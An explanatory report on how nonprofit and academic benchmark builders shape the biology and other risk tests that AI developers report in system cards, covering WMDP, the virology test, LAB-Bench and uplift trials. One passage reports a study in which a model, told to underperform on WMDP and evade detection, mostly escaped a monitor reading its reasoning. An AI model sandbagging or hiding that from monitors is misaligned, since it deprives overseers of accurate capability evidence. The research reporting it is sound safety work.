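# How public benchmark builders shape which AI risks get tested and reported

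## Background: who builds the tests and who reports the results

Companies that develop large AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results in a system card (some developers call it a model card or model report), which comes out with the model and covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. Many of the tests are benchmarks written by universities and nonprofits. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The developer chooses which benchmarks to run and writes the conclusions about the results.

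In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with two sets of safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of ability it calls CB-1. Part of the evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, about laboratory work with viruses. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for expert virologists. Anthropic counts any score at or above that average as notable.

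A somewhat lower score on the outside virology test would probably not have changed the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, which were the same as those on its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic had already been treating earlier models as having CB-1 abilities, and it also had ratings from experts who had spent time trying to get dangerous help out of the model.

### The organisations

The table lists the main outside bodies whose tests or findings turn up in developers' reports.

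| Organisation | Type | Domain | How its tests reach developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Hazardous knowledge, general ability | Publishes benchmarks, often with partners, for developers to run |
| Stanford groups | University | Hacking, among others | Publish tasks and code |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology | Shares question sets with developers; also tests unreleased models itself |
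| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Mathematics and other general ability | Runs benchmarks on released models and publishes the scores |
| FutureHouse | Nonprofit | Biology research | Publishes question sets that developers run or rewrite |
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous work, AI research | Tests models by agreement with developers; publishes methods |
| Irregular | Company | Hacking | Tests models for developers |
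| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Hacking, biology, loss of oversight | Tests models by agreement, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government | Hacking, biology and other security risks | Tests models by agreement with developers |

Some of these bodies have more than one role. SecureBio writes benchmarks that developers run themselves, and it also does pre-release testing, in which a developer gives an outside body access to an unreleased model under agreed terms. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit ran its own benchmarks on an OpenAI model. It took OpenAI's suggestions on how to draw out the model's full ability but kept control of the method. So either a developer or SecureBio may have run the benchmark behind a reported result, and a count of citations alone would not show which.

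Developers also distribute tests through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The major labs share the virology test through the Forum, according to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on dangerous-capability tests. Public credit for a test also depends on the developer. Anthropic published its later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and two days later added a note acknowledging the Center for AI Safety's contribution to the virology test.

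### Safety frameworks and the list of risks

A system card reports on one model. The developer chooses what to look for in that model based on its safety framework, an earlier published policy that names risk domains and the levels of ability at which the company will add safeguards. A risk domain is a class of possible harm that the developer assesses separately, such as biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models, and each new system card updates that assessment.

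*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The most common concerns were biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, but the companies' lists differ. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend), G42 names only biological threats and hacking, and Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for new safeguards.

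METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so at least one test builder has influenced the form of developers' policies by means other than benchmark scores. Regulation now encourages such policies too, and gives the developers it covers a reason to want numerical measures of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories for measurable risk tiers.

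Domain coverage means the set of risk domains on which a developer reports test results. It excludes domains that a framework names but on which the developer has published no results.

### From a published benchmark to a line in a system card

A benchmark's builder picks the subject, writes the questions, sets the scoring rule and decides who may see the questions. The builder usually also recruits people, most often experts, to answer the same questions, and their score is called the human baseline.

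Developers then choose among the tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways its members use them. They compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they judged safe enough to release. They check whether the model can supply a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Or they simulate a large part of an attack to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Benchmarks suit the first use best because they are quick to run and give one number per model. They are weaker evidence for the third, which depends on what people manage to do.

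Running the test involves choices that a single published score doesn't show. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because refusals can hide ability. It had also updated its implementation of the virology test to suit newer models. Under the old implementation, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reverses their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but the reversal suggests that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

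OpenAI handles refusals differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, reports a score of 55.78% on SecureBio's virology questions and an upper bound of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer.

The developer also sets the threshold that a score has to cross. Anthropic uses the experts' average, about 22%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile score among the same experts. A model that scored 25% would therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Both companies' models now score so far above both thresholds that the choice makes no practical difference.

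AI developers sometimes modify a public test before using it. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse set about faulty laboratory procedures, and made them open-ended, which is harder. Because the format had changed, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for a new baseline and set the threshold at 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%. This was the only one of four tests for OpenAI's "High" level of biological ability on which the model scored below the threshold, and OpenAI still treated the model as High as a precaution.

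The last step, turning a handful of scores into a verdict, is the least transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, complained about it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), when Anthropic released the next model in the series that November. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. There may be no such number, because whether a skill is dangerous depends on information that no answer key contains. The think tank CSIS argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who is using the model and what else they already have.

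Finally, developers retire tests, and a test's builder cannot prevent it. The usual reason is saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four High-level biology tests for this reason, both of which it created with outside experts. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test that is far from saturated. In this test, models must design DNA fragments that would get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic worries that a good score is weak evidence that the designs would work biologically.

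### Open, restricted and private tests

Anyone can download an open benchmark, so developers can use it in ways its builders did not plan. One example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from the Center for AI Safety and partners. It is a hazard-proxy benchmark, meaning it tests knowledge close to a dangerous activity because nobody can safely test the activity itself. OpenAI used WMDP to find out whether GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities on request. When OpenAI told the model to underperform, its score dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed.

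The builder of a restricted benchmark publishes the design and the scores but shares most of the questions only with approved users. The virology test is restricted in this way, and two concerns support this. Questions that circulate online can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. And in virology, according to SecureBio's and the Center for AI Safety's announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert troubleshooting is useful both to legitimate researchers and to people planning harm, which is a reason not to post a full answer key. The first concern applies outside biology too. FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from Epoch AI, is a capability benchmark, meaning that it measures general ability rather than a particular danger, yet Epoch AI lets visitors read models' work on only ten of its questions.

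Only the developer and its partners have access to fully private tests. For example, OpenAI has an unpublished set of 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, which it wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. An in-house test is one that a developer builds and runs itself. Anthropic uses the term more broadly. It reports that it ran most of its evaluations "in-house", and these include tests that outsiders designed.

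In biology, then, the questions in a "public benchmark" are often restricted. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of developers' model cards, uses the more exact phrase "publicly described" for the three most common biology benchmarks. SecureBio puts all its model scores on a public dashboard, covering nine companies and more than three years, so the results are easy to find but harder to check. Anthropic announced a score of 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Because those questions are open, Epoch AI could run the test 16 times itself. It reported an average of 55% and attributed the gap to differences in settings. Nobody without access to the virology questions can run the same kind of check on Mythos 5.1.

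Private access to the model raises a separate difficulty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Three kinds of influence

An outside group could influence this process in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. It could add a domain to the list, so that developers assess a class of harm they would otherwise have left out. It could set how a domain is measured by choosing the questions, format and scoring rule. Or it could set what a score means by choosing the human baseline, the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it.

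In the virology case, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety largely decided how models were measured. OpenAI uses SecureBio's preferred scoring, which gives credit only when a response selects every true statement and no false ones. Both builders and developers influenced how the results were interpreted. The builders supplied the experts' scores, and each developer chose its own point of comparison among them. Nothing in either system card suggests that biology is on the list of risks because of the test.

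That gap leaves room for another explanation, that developers choose their risk domains first, for their own reasons, and then pick whatever tests are convenient. The Frontier Model Forum describes roughly this order: developers identify broad domains, work out threat scenarios with experts, and use the scenarios to inform the tests. The Forum represents the developers and was describing good practice, so real decisions may have been less orderly. The September system cards fit this account fairly well. Anthropic is dropping a SecureBio test but keeping the domain. It also assesses harmful manipulation with its own simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic had included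 manipulation among its risk domains without a test that could give a clear answer.

The rival explanation accounts less well for how risks are measured. A developer that picks the convenient test still adopts the builder's idea of what the danger is, and if only a few tests exist, several developers will adopt the same idea. The explanation may also fit some companies better than others. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on benchmark scores in their frameworks. When a company writes a benchmark score into its policy, choosing the test and choosing the threshold are almost one decision.

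## Biology and chemistry tests scored against experts

WMDP, sections of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test are the outside tests that appear most often in the biology and chemistry parts of developers' system cards. Developers use all three as evidence about weapons risk, but the builders had different aims. The Center for AI Safety and its partners wrote WMDP partly to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. FutureHouse wanted to know whether models could assist scientists, and SecureBio wanted to measure how well models could help with practical laboratory work on viruses.

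### WMDP and the removal of knowledge

By early 2024, governments and the larger AI companies were already testing whether models could help people develop weapons, but mostly in private and on a small number of scenarios. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, cited these limits as a reason to publish an open set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. The benchmark gave outsiders a way to work on a risk that large developers had already chosen to study, so it probably didn't prompt any of them to start testing for biological weapons.

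The other reason was unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and a determined user may get around the refusal. Researchers working on unlearning needed a public measure of whether it had worked.

That second purpose affected the choice of questions. The writers, who were academics and technical consultants, sorted knowledge into general science worth keeping, openly dangerous material, and a category in between. They drew their questions from the middle category, reasoning that a model which lost that knowledge would lose much of the dangerous material too. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more specialists then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers reviewed the set against US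 export controls. The whole project cost more than $200,000.

WMDP has 1,520 biology questions and 412 chemistry questions according to its paper, but 1,273 and 408 according to Epoch AI's June 2025 review of developers' biology testing. Two published WMDP scores may therefore not come from exactly the same set of questions.

Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method on two openly available models. On the larger one, Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the method was less precise than those averages suggest, because the model's score on ordinary virology questions in the general test also halved, from 56.6% to 27.7%. In another experiment, further training on computing text restored the hacking knowledge that a model had unlearned, which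 is a serious weakness for any model that people can download and retrain. The team left chemistry out of the unlearning work because it wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

They also checked whether scores on the public questions reflect more dangerous knowledge. During the review they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on those questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public set fairly represents the withheld one, although it comes from two fairly small models, and the withheld questions are also multiple-choice.

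According to the paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so some correct answers may be memorized. Li and colleagues suggested using a threshold on WMDP to flag a model for closer examination, such as questioning by biosecurity experts.

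Scores on WMDP's biology questions had little room to rise, which limited the benchmark's use as a warning sign. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on them in the original paper. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on the virology test, puts the human expert baseline on WMDP at 60% and the score of OpenAI's o1 at about 87%. If that baseline is right, GPT-4 was already well ahead of the experts when the benchmark came out.

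Only one of these tests includes chemistry questions, and nearly a third of those questions cover general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the chemistry questions. Epoch AI's comparison lists human baseline data for the biology questions but none for the chemistry questions. Public benchmarks therefore help developers interpret a chemistry score much less than a biology score.

### LAB-Bench and the research assistant

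FutureHouse's stated goal is to automate scientific research. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, covering tasks such as finding facts in papers and databases, reading figures and planning laboratory procedures. The hardest are 41 "Cloning Scenarios", multi-step problems that should take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each. The announcement presents high scores as desirable and doesn't mention weapons. Rodriques considers matching people in every category necessary for a useful research assistant, and high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios probably sufficient to show that an assistant adds value.

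Developers can still argue that a weapon maker needs many of the same skills as a research assistant. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but it means a company can report the same score as either scientific progress or a warning sign. Developers themselves linked the skills to danger, using FutureHouse's method of measuring them.

The human comparison has flaws that favor both sides. People could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools, which put the models at a disadvantage in the four categories that depend on searching or computing. On the Cloning Scenarios, though, the human evaluators often decided a question wasn't worth their time. Rodriques conceded that that baseline may be too low for trained molecular biologists, and expected human baselines to become less meaningful as tests get harder.

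When the benchmark launched, every model scored well below people on nearly all of it. By April 2025, according to AI Frontiers, o3 had reached 78% on ProtocolQA, the section about faulty procedures, against 79% for human experts. FutureHouse had withheld a fifth of the questions to detect models that had trained on the public ones. Laurent (2026) announced a successor, *LABBench2*, for the company Edison Scientific. Like the original, it is meant to measure progress towards automated discovery.

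### How SecureBio built the virology test

SecureBio thought exam-style questions missed the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. Much of that work consists of finding out why an experiment failed, and the knowledge for this is often tacit, learned from practice and colleagues and seldom written down. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the SecureBio team tried to turn such knowledge into questions with answers.

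SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six years), many of them at a scientific conference. They submitted more than 500 questions based on problems in their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and threw out any they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each one describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The set concentrates on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and leaves out a small amount of material SecureBio judged too hazardous.

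SecureBio says 68 experts contributed questions to the benchmark, while AI Frontiers says 57 virologists helped develop it. The lower count may exclude contributors whose questions failed review.

For the human baseline, each expert answered questions matched to their stated specialties, excluding any they had written or reviewed, and could use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the experts when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. That percentile is a fairer comparison than the two averages because each expert saw only part of the test. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

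The experts' score of 22.1% is surprisingly low for questions in their own field. SecureBio thinks this is because each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and individual experts are worse at guessing this consensus than it had expected. Models learn from the writings of the whole field, so they may be better at guessing it. If so, the experts' score partly measures disagreement among virologists, and a model can do well by giving the answer most of them would settle on. Such answers would still be useful to someone stuck on a laboratory problem, but a model with twice the experts' score doesn't necessarily have twice their skill.

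### The effect of the scoring rule

Another part of the explanation is SecureBio's preferred multiple-response format, which gives credit only for selecting all the true statements and no others. A question with five statements has 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a four-option question with one correct answer, such as those in WMDP.

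This makes percentages on the two tests hard to compare. Someone who knows the answers to a fraction *k* of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the experts' 60% on WMDP would mean they knew about 47% of the answers. Guessing adds very little to a score on the virology test.

The rule also gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is *p*⁵. The experts' 22.1% then corresponds to about 74% accuracy per statement, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. These figures are rough because statements within a question are related. Still, they suggest that o3, which scores about twice as high as the experts when all five judgements must be right, would score about eleven percentage points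 higher if each statement were scored separately.

All-or-nothing credit makes sense for laboratory advice, where one bad suggestion can spoil an experiment. It also gives the benchmark's builder much influence over how alarming the result looks. Epoch AI points out that multiple-response questions are harder for models than the single-answer or open-ended versions of the same test. SecureBio also gave the experts multiple-response questions, so a developer that switches to an easier format can't fairly compare its model's score with the experts' 22.1%.

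### Scores since 2025

The top scores have kept rising. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 56% and Mythos 5.1 about 58%.

This rise is slower than the earlier one. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compared 27 models released over about three years and found that the best score on the text-only virology questions had risen more than fourfold. The most recent evidence, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026), also suggests gradual change. It describes mixed results relative to earlier models and no distinct step change in biological ability.

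A model can beat all the experts without saturating the test. Anthropic called the virology test saturated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 because the model had passed the human baseline. Epoch AI thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it was implausible that more than half the answer key was wrong. Test scores still separate models today, but expert percentiles no longer separate the top ones, because a model can't do better than the 100th percentile.

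SecureBio's public dashboard shows the virology scores alongside scores from more than a dozen other measures. SecureBio runs the models through one pipeline with identical settings, which removes some of the differences that make scores in system cards hard to compare. It also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using a method borrowed from Epoch AI's general index.

The dashboard also covers refusals. BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, tests whether a model declines dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A system card describes the model at launch, so it can't record that kind of change.

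### What a high score is evidence of

Epoch AI rated the virology test as much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. It thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because the builders had designed them for unlearning and hadn't tried to capture practical laboratory skill. It criticized LAB-Bench because FutureHouse had made the ProtocolQA questions by inserting artificial errors into published procedures. Real mistakes may look different, and a person planning harm could look up the correct procedure.

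Epoch AI's broader argument also applies to the virology test. A model that scores poorly on these tests probably adds little to the risk, but one that scores well might be dangerous, or might be good at answering questions and much less useful to an amateur in a lab. The tests provide little evidence about physical skill or access to equipment and materials. Even so, Epoch AI gave special weight to scores above the expert baseline on the virology test. It concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

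Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, had said much the same about high and low scores a year earlier, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They had also addressed physical bottlenecks, arguing that automation and outsourced laboratory services may loosen them and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. Both claims are plausible, but multiple-choice scores can't confirm them.

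SecureBio also says that the virology test doesn't measure hazardousness as such, since the methods are standard ones that scientists use every day for good purposes. It partly accepts the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions, but replies that manuals and chatbots can take a beginner to the point where things go wrong, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced help. A model can also score well without being used in practice. Almost all of the test's participants thought that a model as good as they were at these problems would make them much more productive, yet none of those SecureBio asked was using one in their work.

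SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is the fullest reply to the critics. It ranks arguments from first principles as the lowest form of evidence, followed by tests of models, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents. The essay accepts most of the critics' points, including that answers leak into training data, that developers have a reason to keep dangerous scores low, and that nobody understands well how a score relates to the potential for harm. It still argues for testing, largely because of cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and a fraction of that to run on each new model, while a large uplift study costs millions and may be out of date when the next models appear.

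That is a good reason to run benchmarks, but it doesn't settle what their results mean. SecureBio proposes combining benchmarks with uplift studies. Researchers would look for test questions on which a model's performance predicts how much it helped people in an uplift study, then use those questions to estimate the effect of later models. SecureBio compares this with vaccine research, where a blood measurement can stand in for a clinical outcome once scientists have established the link between them. No such link has yet been established for biology benchmarks. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who were running SecureBio and its AI group at the time, called it an open question in *2025 in Review*.

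AI Frontiers made a much stronger claim when the virology test came out, arguing that publicly available models with virologists' skills raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they extend those skills from a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of users. The test doesn't support an estimate that large, because its questions cover only one part of the work and the calculation assumes that a user with a good adviser is about as capable as an expert.

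The same commentary argues, more convincingly, that some companies set the threshold for concern so high that a real virologist would fall below it. About four in five of the virologists who set the baseline on this test would have fallen short of OpenAI's threshold, though any of them might be capable of serious harm. This objection applies less to Anthropic's threshold, which is lower.

Dropping every old test because of saturation would probably be a mistake. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, analysed benchmark results with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Many tasks were no longer informative about new models, but a harder group still was, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers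 think are relevant to real risks. This weakens the idea that models are only improving on quiz questions, although the tasks' relevance to risk is still theoretical.

### SecureBio's later tests

SecureBio has since built tests for other kinds of skill. The table gives the results for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment.

| Test | Type of skill | GPT-5.5 | Compared with experts |
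|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday molecular biology in the laboratory | 56.2% | Above all who took it |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | Above all who took it |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a few specialists have | 53.2% | Above all, except one who answered only two questions |
| ABC-Bench | Carrying out computer-based biology tasks with software tools | Three separate scores | Above the median on each task |
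| ABLE | Planning and running a project with specialised biology AI models | Mostly refused | Experts attempted only three of the nine tasks |

World Class Bio has 96 questions with written answers, which a grader marks against lists of points that must or must not appear. Experts score below 15% on it, according to a note from SecureBio executive director Ben Mueller in Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post marking the organization's change of leadership.

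ABC-Bench and ABLE test agents, models that can use software and work through a task in many steps. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists who could also program and gave them up to five hours per task without AI help. These experts averaged 33% on designing DNA fragments, 22% on a harder design problem related to the safety screening of DNA orders, and 20% on writing code for a laboratory robot. All eight models beat the median expert on every task for which they gave usable answers. The models did best where published methods exist and worst on the screening task, which calls for more original thinking.

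The expert scores come from only 9 to 13 people per task, and some of them lost marks through programming errors. The low baseline may therefore reflect how few people are skilled in both biology and programming as much as it reflects biology alone.

Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions for a routine DNA assembly, and a person loaded them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts worked. The model had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work there. The simulation understated the model's practical ability here, whereas critics usually worry that benchmarks overstate it, but three runs of a standard procedure are limited evidence.

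Refusals are a bigger problem for these tests than for the original one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the screening task, even though the wording hid its purpose. On the human pathogen test, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio can score the remaining answers, but those questions may be easier or harder than the ones the model refused. Testers can no longer take the reassurance that Epoch AI described from a low or missing score, unless they have a helpful-only model or some other way to measure the model's full ability. SecureBio similarly notes that testers can rule out a danger only as reliably as they can draw out the ability. Open-weight models seldom refused the ABC-Bench tasks, so their results are easier to interpret.

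Outsiders also have less access to the newer tests. Mueller and Donoughe describe World Class Bio and the molecular biology and human pathogen tests as non-public, and say that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several developers. According to Mueller's note in Donoughe's post, SecureBio doesn't offer ABLE on open licence and keeps it for independent assessments. Developers therefore can't choose the most convenient way to run ABLE, which gives SecureBio more control over measurement than it would have with an open benchmark.

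The industry has also helped decide which tests exist. The same note says that SecureBio's AI programme began in response to demand from AI companies, and Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists the virology test among the benchmarks that the industry body supported through its AI Safety Fund. This fits the view that developers were already worried about biological risks and paid outsiders to measure them, though it doesn't mean the companies wrote the questions or wanted a particular result.

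SecureBio is preparing a second version of the virology test, but harder questions from experts are of limited use. SecureBio found that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on some questions in the first version, and it isn't obvious whether the models or the key are right. Donoughe argues that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers. SecureBio is now working on questions that an experiment can settle, such as predicting the result of a study that hasn't been run. Donoughe admits that this won't work for judging a new idea or a choice of research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the model was right.

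## Trials that measure people using the models

An expert who writes a benchmark question has already described the experiment, picked out the relevant details and listed the possible answers. A beginner stuck in a laboratory has to work out what to ask the model, judge its reply and act on it. Researchers run uplift trials to find out how much of a model's ability remains useful when people have to do those steps themselves.

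### The design of an uplift trial

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Someone planning harm without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos, so the trial should measure what the model adds to them. With enough participants, random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other.

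Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose a harmless stand-in that requires many of the same skills. They also write a scoring rubric, ideally before anyone sees the results. For written work, this may be an answer key or a list of points a good answer contains. For laboratory work, it can be a measurement, such as the share of cells still alive. Scorers shouldn't know which group a sample came from.

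Two common measures of the effect are the risk ratio and the odds ratio. If a fraction *p*₁ of the group with models and a fraction *p*₀ of the control group succeed, the risk ratio is *p*₁/*p*₀ and the odds ratio is [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]. Whenever the models help, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio.

### Novices answering written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the virology test, LAB-Bench and several of SecureBio's later benchmarks. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and the company Scale AI. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds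 and some programming experience, took the long design and coding tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to work either with models or without them. Participants working with models could consult several leading models of mid-2025.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. The two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the human pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% and 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

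Novices using the models usually scored lower than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, the novices scored 42.2%, while the best model scored 60.5%. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the best model 49.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices beat every model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on such questions. A more mundane possible explanation is that a few participants found the questions posted online, which led the team to stop collecting data on that test early.

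On one task set, a long virology design problem, the group with models did no better than the control group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from models.

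The study is good evidence that beginners can get expert-level answers from a model. But the researchers scored people on benchmark questions, so we can't tell from it whether being good at those questions makes anyone better at laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on trials were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one for the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They chose which companies' models to offer partly by the models' scores on the virology test and two sections of LAB-Bench, so the trial is a fairly direct check on whether high scores carry over to practical work.

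The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone took a short course in using AI models before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the group with models and 76 to the control group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no training except in safety. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein. Together, these tasks model much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task had a measured standard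 for success and an easier milestone. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before scoring so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five in the control group (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

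Only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the trial can't distinguish no effect from a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates it observed, it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The headline result counts against the very large effects that some people expected from the benchmark scores, but it doesn't prove that the models were useless.

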